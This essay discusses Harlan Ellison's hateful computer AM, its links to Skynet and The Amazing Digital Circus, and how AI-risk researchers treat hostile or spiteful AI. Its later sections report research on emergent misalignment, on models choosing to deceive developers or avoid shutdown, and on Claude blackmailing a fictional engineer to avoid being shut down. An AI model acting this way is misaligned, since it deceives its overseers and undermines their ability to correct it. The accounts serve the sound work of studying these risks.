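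Ellison played AM again in a BBC radio version in 2002, opposite the actor David Soul. Night Dive Studios brought its reissue of the game to modern consoles in March 2025. Nobody seems to have made a film, though Ellison said in 2013 that the story was under option, adding, "God knows if it'll ever get made."

### Skynet

In the same interview, Ellison said that AM "makes the Terminator look like a bunny rabbit". He had two grievances about the Terminator films that people often treat as one.

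Ellison complained that *The Terminator* (1984) had copied "Soldier", an episode he wrote in 1964 for the television series *The Outer Limits*. In the film, Skynet, a military computer that has turned on humanity, sends a killer robot back in time. In "Soldier", a soldier from a future war lands in the present with an enemy close behind him. Hemdale and Orion, the companies responsible for the film, settled without a trial. They paid Ellison and added a line to the credits acknowledging his works without naming them, which may be why some people think it covers AM.

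James Cameron, the film's director and co-writer, never accepted that he owed Ellison anything. He told his biographer Rebecca Keegan that it was a nuisance suit and that he had wanted the companies to fight it. By his account, they warned him that he would be liable for the damages if they fought and lost, and he agreed to settle because he had no money. He also called Ellison a parasite. The credit links the film to Ellison's television work, but no court ruled on whether Cameron had copied it. The dispute was about a soldier travelling through time and did not involve AM.

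Ellison made the other accusation to Toperzer in 2013, saying Cameron had stolen the idea of linking the Russian, Chinese and American computers and used it for Skynet in *Terminator 2* (1991). No settlement or credit supports this, and neither does the film. Skynet in *Terminator 2* is a single American defence system. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, a plan that depends on Russia still having its own forces. In the first film, a soldier from the future mentions "defense network computers" in the plural, but he never suggests that any of them are foreign.

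Ellison wasn't the first to write about linked superpower computers either. In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, which promptly detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The two machines demand a connection and soon exchange ideas that their builders can't follow. When the governments cut the line, the computers use their missiles to get it back, and they eventually rule the world as one mind. Hollywood filmed the novel in 1970, so a director could have taken the idea from there.

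None of this means that Ellison took the idea from Jones. The novel came out only months before Ellison's story, and if he really spent a year and a half writing the story, he may have started first. Colossus also has quite different aims from AM, since it means to govern people for their own good and expects them to love it eventually.

Skynet and AM are broadly similar, since both are war computers that become self-aware and turn on their own side as well as the enemy. Cameron may have known Ellison's story, but the films contain nothing that he could only have got from it. The two computers also have different motives. Skynet attacks people who are trying to switch it off and, unlike AM, keeps nobody alive to torture.

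### AM as a fun-loving ringmaster

Ellison's influence on *The Amazing Digital Circus* is much easier to establish, because the series' creator has acknowledged it. The animator Gooseworx made the series with the Australian studio Glitch. It began on YouTube in October 2023 and finished in June 2026 after nine episodes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Amazing Digital Circus, The* quotes Gooseworx's description of it as Ellison's story "with the aesthetic of an I Spy book", a picture-puzzle book full of toys. Looper's *The Amazing Digital Circus' Inspiration Is A Deeply Disturbing Story* quotes a post in which she calls the series "very inspired by" the story, except that AM, "a living embodiment of hate", has become "a fun-loving wacky little guy".

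She also drew on the computer animation of the 1990s and early 2000s, which she told Cartoon Brew she loved because it looked "kinda bad and creepy" and its makers would put in anything they liked. The 1995 game may have influenced her too, since its AM also sends the captives into one invented adventure after another, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that it did.

Caine, in *The Amazing Digital Circus*, is an AI ringmaster with a set of false teeth for a head. He runs a virtual circus that its human inhabitants can't leave. Pomni, the newest, puts on a headset and finds herself in the body of a jester. She can't remember her name and has to take a new one, somewhat as Nimdok has to answer to a name that AM picked. People who lose hope "abstract", or turn into mindless monsters, and Caine shuts them in a cellar. In the seventh episode he lets the captives find a fake exit. AM similarly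 lets its captives find canned food but gives them no can opener.

AM plays its trick out of spite, whereas Caine hopes that the captives will decide to stay with him. According to a fan site, The Amazing Digital Circus Wiki, Gooseworx has said that Caine isn't evil, just obliviously mischievous. Kinger, one of the captives, turns out to be a programmer who helped build Caine as a creative AI that could have its own ideas. In the later editions of Ellison's story, AM suffers because it can do nothing with its creativity, while Caine is free to use his but suffers because nobody enjoys the results. When the captives give him no votes in a poll for favourite character, he starts to break down, and by the eighth episode he is tormenting them on purpose. He ends up acting much like AM, but because they rejected him. Ellison's comparison of AM to an unloved child probably fits Caine better than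 AM.

After one episode, Looper thought Caine was keeping people alive to torture them, and guessed that they might escape only by dying, with Pomni left behind like Ted. Instead, Kinger accidentally deletes Caine while trying to repair him. The captives then learn that they are copies of scanned brains whose originals are living ordinary lives outside, so they have no bodies to return to. One of them, Jax, can't bear this and abstracts. The others decide to make a life in the circus, and Caine, who has survived, comes back sorry and less powerful to help them. Ted has to kill his friends because AM will never relent, whereas Gooseworx's characters can go on living with their captor because she let him change.

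The series has reached far more people than the game did. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the first episode had over 317 million views in seven months. In a small survey that YouTube published in 2024, 22 per cent of Americans aged 14 to 24 had heard of the show, and many of them must have come across Caine before AM. The last episode opened in cinemas on 4 June 2026, two weeks before its online release. Glitch has since announced a seven-part spin-off, *Sideshow*, which starts on 11 December. Burlingame (2026) reports in *The Amazing Digital Circus is Launching a Spinoff -- Next Week* that Gooseworx has finished telling her own story and will only advise on the spin-off.

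## How AI-risk writers and researchers use the idea of a machine that hates

In the best-known argument that AI could kill everyone, the AI does not hate people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wrote in 2008 that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you". It would kill you only because it had another use for your atoms. AM is a hostile AI, which harms people because it wants to. Yudkowsky was describing an indifferent AI, which harms people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. If he is right, AM is a misleading picture of the danger, because people watching for hatred could easily miss a machine that has none.

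### Why keep anyone alive?

In 2016, Yudkowsky restated the argument by asking the economist Bryan Caplan which of its steps he denied, and Caplan (2016) published the question with his answers. One step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't automatically be kinder. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Another step is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals will pursue many of the same things as means to those goals. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against you, but it could make more paperclips by using the atoms in your body.

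The same reasoning works for almost any goal. More matter and energy will usually help a machine achieve it. People use up matter and energy, and they might also switch the machine off or build a rival. Killing them solves both problems. Keeping them alive continually uses resources, so the machine will do it only if living people help with the goal or are part of it.

AM uses resources to keep its captives alive and torture them for 109 years, and gets nothing in return except their pain. Only a machine with a goal specifically about people would do this, and Yudkowsky argues that very few possible goals are about people.

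Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they answer that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They expect it to consume the Earth for resources and discuss stranger outcomes mainly to explain why they consider them unlikely. They don't mention AM there.

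*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* comes closer to Ellison by conceding that a machine might care about people in some distorted way. It imagines an AI that preserves humanity but edits it to suit its own tastes, and another that grants people's spiteful and vengeful wishes along with their better ones. It doubts that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever ideas appear in their training text. A footnote adds that if they did, an AI with no bias towards the ideas people like would care about Hell about as much as Heaven. On the same site, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* says that the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found humans the most interesting thing possible. AM's captives are in roughly this position, although the answer about caring doesn't mention AM.

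Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, think an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers believed, because it could have many reasons to keep humans alive. For example, it might enslave a few of them to build its infrastructure. They expect that reason to no longer apply once the AI has better technology. AM is long past that point, and its captives do no work.

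### Worse than extinction

Even if nearly all dangerous machines would be indifferent, the hostile ones could still matter. They are one concern of people who study s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. But the importance of a risk depends on how bad the outcome is as well as how likely it is. An outcome a thousand times less likely than extinction but ten thousand times worse adds ten times as much to the expected harm.

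Moral theories disagree about whether anything could be ten thousand times worse than extinction. Some put preventing extreme suffering ahead of nearly everything else. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, may care more about the happy lives that extinction would prevent. The Center also argues that very few people work on s-risks, so an extra person might achieve more there than in preventing extinction.

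A second objection is that nobody can predict what will reduce suffering in the distant future. The Center replies that some events lock in what comes after them. One such event would be the rise of an AI that defeated its rivals and could protect its goals from interference, and people alive today may be able to influence those goals. AM illustrates this kind of lock-in, since its captives cannot change its mind or replace it.

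AM doesn't cause an s-risk in the strict sense, though, because the definition requires suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". AM has the motive, but it has killed nearly everyone it could have tortured, leaving only five people to suffer for a century. The guide's historical comparison is factory farming, which was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

An s-risk also does not require a machine like AM. The Center distinguishes intended suffering from suffering that is incidental to something else. For example, an AI might run detailed simulations of evolution, and if the simulated animals can feel, the AI would create enormous suffering without caring either way. So an indifferent machine could also produce an outcome worse than extinction, a possibility that tends to be easy to miss in the slogan about atoms.

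Turchin and Denkenberger cite Ellison's story (as "I have no mouth but I must scream") when they suggest that an AI might "upgrade" humans so that they could suffer more. This is a reasonable description of what AM does to Ted at the end. But they cite it under the heading of AI that someone has programmed to be evil, such as one that a hacker builds to torture people, whereas AM's builders never asked it to torture anyone. They use the story as an illustration, not as evidence that such a machine is likely.

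### How training might produce spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examine how training could make an AI cruel even if nobody programs it to be. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other people's or agents' wishes as an end in itself. This definition excludes an AI that harms people only to get their resources.

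One of their routes to spite is competition during training. Suppose developers train several agents together and keep only the highest scorer. Two agents have 10 and 12 points, and the one behind can either gain 1 point or cut its rival's score by 3. If the developers rewarded each agent for its own score, it should gain the point. If they keep only the winner, it should attack, because it would win 10 to 9 instead of losing 11 to 12. Over many such contests, training may favour agents that prefer others to do badly for its own sake, and that preference may persist after the contests end.

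War is also a contest of this kind, so AM might have learned spite from its original job. But Ted says AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to use it for. In Macé and colleagues' terms, this makes AM vengeful, because it wants to hurt those it believes have wronged it. A machine that learned spite through competition would have it before anyone had done anything to it, and wouldn't need to be conscious or imprisoned.

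The two explanations also suggest different precautions. If Ted is right, the builders should have given AM some freedom, or never made it conscious. Macé and colleagues propose changes to training, such as judging agents on their own performance and replacing zero-sum games. They also suggest filtering out examples of human spite when an AI learns by imitation. That proposal is closer to Ellison's remark that AM has its makers' flaws.

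Their account of excessive punishment fits AM well. In game theory, a player with a "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until the other side cheats once, then punishes it forever. If every agent in training expects this, none of them cheats, so the punishment never happens and training has no chance to correct it for being too harsh. After training, an agent might punish people without limit the first time someone crosses it, even when this serves no purpose. AM's revenge also serves no purpose, because there is nobody left for it to deter.

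Macé and colleagues present these ideas as possibilities and report no experiment in which an AI became spiteful. They write that even among humans, a general wish to impose large costs on others is rare, although the desire for revenge is widespread. They also aren't confident that developers could remove spite from an AI whose training had otherwise gone wrong. Spite is a plausible route to something like AM, but nobody knows how likely it is.

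### A model that plays the villain

Some of the closest experimental work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that had already learned to behave well and trained them further on computer code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because broad bad behaviour appears after training on one narrow task.

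Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, so further training on code can't be the cause by itself. Training on insecure code that came with an educational purpose didn't have the effect either. This second result is more revealing because both insecure datasets teach the model to write bad code, but only the one without the educational purpose suggests that the code's author means harm.

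The most likely explanation is that the model learns what sort of character writes such code and then answers everything else in that character. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model's written reasoning referred to adopting a "bad boy persona", according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to a podcast episode on the work of Owain Evans, a co-author of the study. In another study, Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, and the model began to identify itself as Hitler.

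If one of these models were asked which fictional AI it admires and it named AM, the answer would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that the model hates anyone. A model playing an evil computer could give this answer just by knowing AM's reputation, much as the other model could call itself Hitler without having any of his history. AM's hatred is different because it controls what AM does for more than a century, and AM devotes vast resources to it. To find something similar in a language model, researchers would have to show that it goes out of its way to hurt people in many different situations, even when this interferes with its other goals.

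A model that is only playing a villain could still do real damage if it can send emails or run programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls malicious personas "especially concerning from an s-risk perspective" in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), and argues in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing them would probably reduce the risk of extinction too. It has worked on a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly ask for the bad behaviour. Because the instructions then explain the behaviour, training is less likely to give the model a malicious character, as with the educational code.

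These results also weaken the argument from indifference a little. The paperclip maximizer has a goal with no connection to human feelings, but language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that a malicious character in today's models is weak evidence of how a far more capable machine would behave. They expect that an AI would lose most of any odd preferences it did pick up from its training text once it began to reflect on and modify itself. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want in training may want something quite different when it is smarter, and the same should be true of a malicious one.

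### Whether stories of evil AI make AI worse

If models can take on characters from their training text, stories about murderous computers might help to produce the behaviour they warn about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models, small by current standards, on text that differed in what it included about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, including text about evil machines such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

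They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They counted one of the actions as misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any of the later training that companies use to make chatbots behave well. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

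| What the model had read | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. The extra bad documents raised the rate of misbehaviour by 6 percentage points on questions they covered and had no effect on the rest. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so even 51 per cent doesn't show a strong preference for misbehaviour. After the later training, the model given the bad documents did better than the one given ordinary text, although adding such documents in another way did cause lasting harm. The good documents still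 helped after the later training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given the good documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model given ordinary text.

The filtered model is the closest thing to a test of whether existing writing about AI does harm, and it did behave better. But the filter also removed news, technical papers and arguments about AI risk, so the improvement can't be credited to removing science fiction in particular. Warnings from people like Yudkowsky might do as much harm as Ellison's story.

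Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has blamed science fiction more directly. In its earlier tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, because the company's safety training had not prepared it for situations in which it could act on its own. They found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was partly leaving behind the character Anthropic had trained.

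They then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but misbehaviour fell significantly in the tests. In a larger experiment, they combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. The constitution documents may have caused much of this second drop, so it can't be attributed to the stories alone.

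Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by training a model without science fiction. Good stories could help even if bad ones didn't cause the problem. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) puts the blame on fiction, but Anthropic's own phrase in the article, "internet text that portrays AI as evil", covers much more.

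There is even less evidence about Ellison's story itself. Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from the main body of training text, while the story is only thirteen magazine pages long. Because the story is famous, models are also trained on summaries, reviews and fan discussions of AM, but neither study separated these from other text. To measure the story's effect, researchers would have to train two models whose training text differed only in what it included about AM.

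The tests would probably have to change too. Tice and colleagues test for actions that would help a machine with almost any goal, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and Anthropic's blackmail test is similar. Yudkowsky expects these actions from an indifferent AI, and Skynet's attack on the people trying to switch it off would also count. AM's torture gives it no such advantage, so a model that had learned cruelty from AM might still pass.
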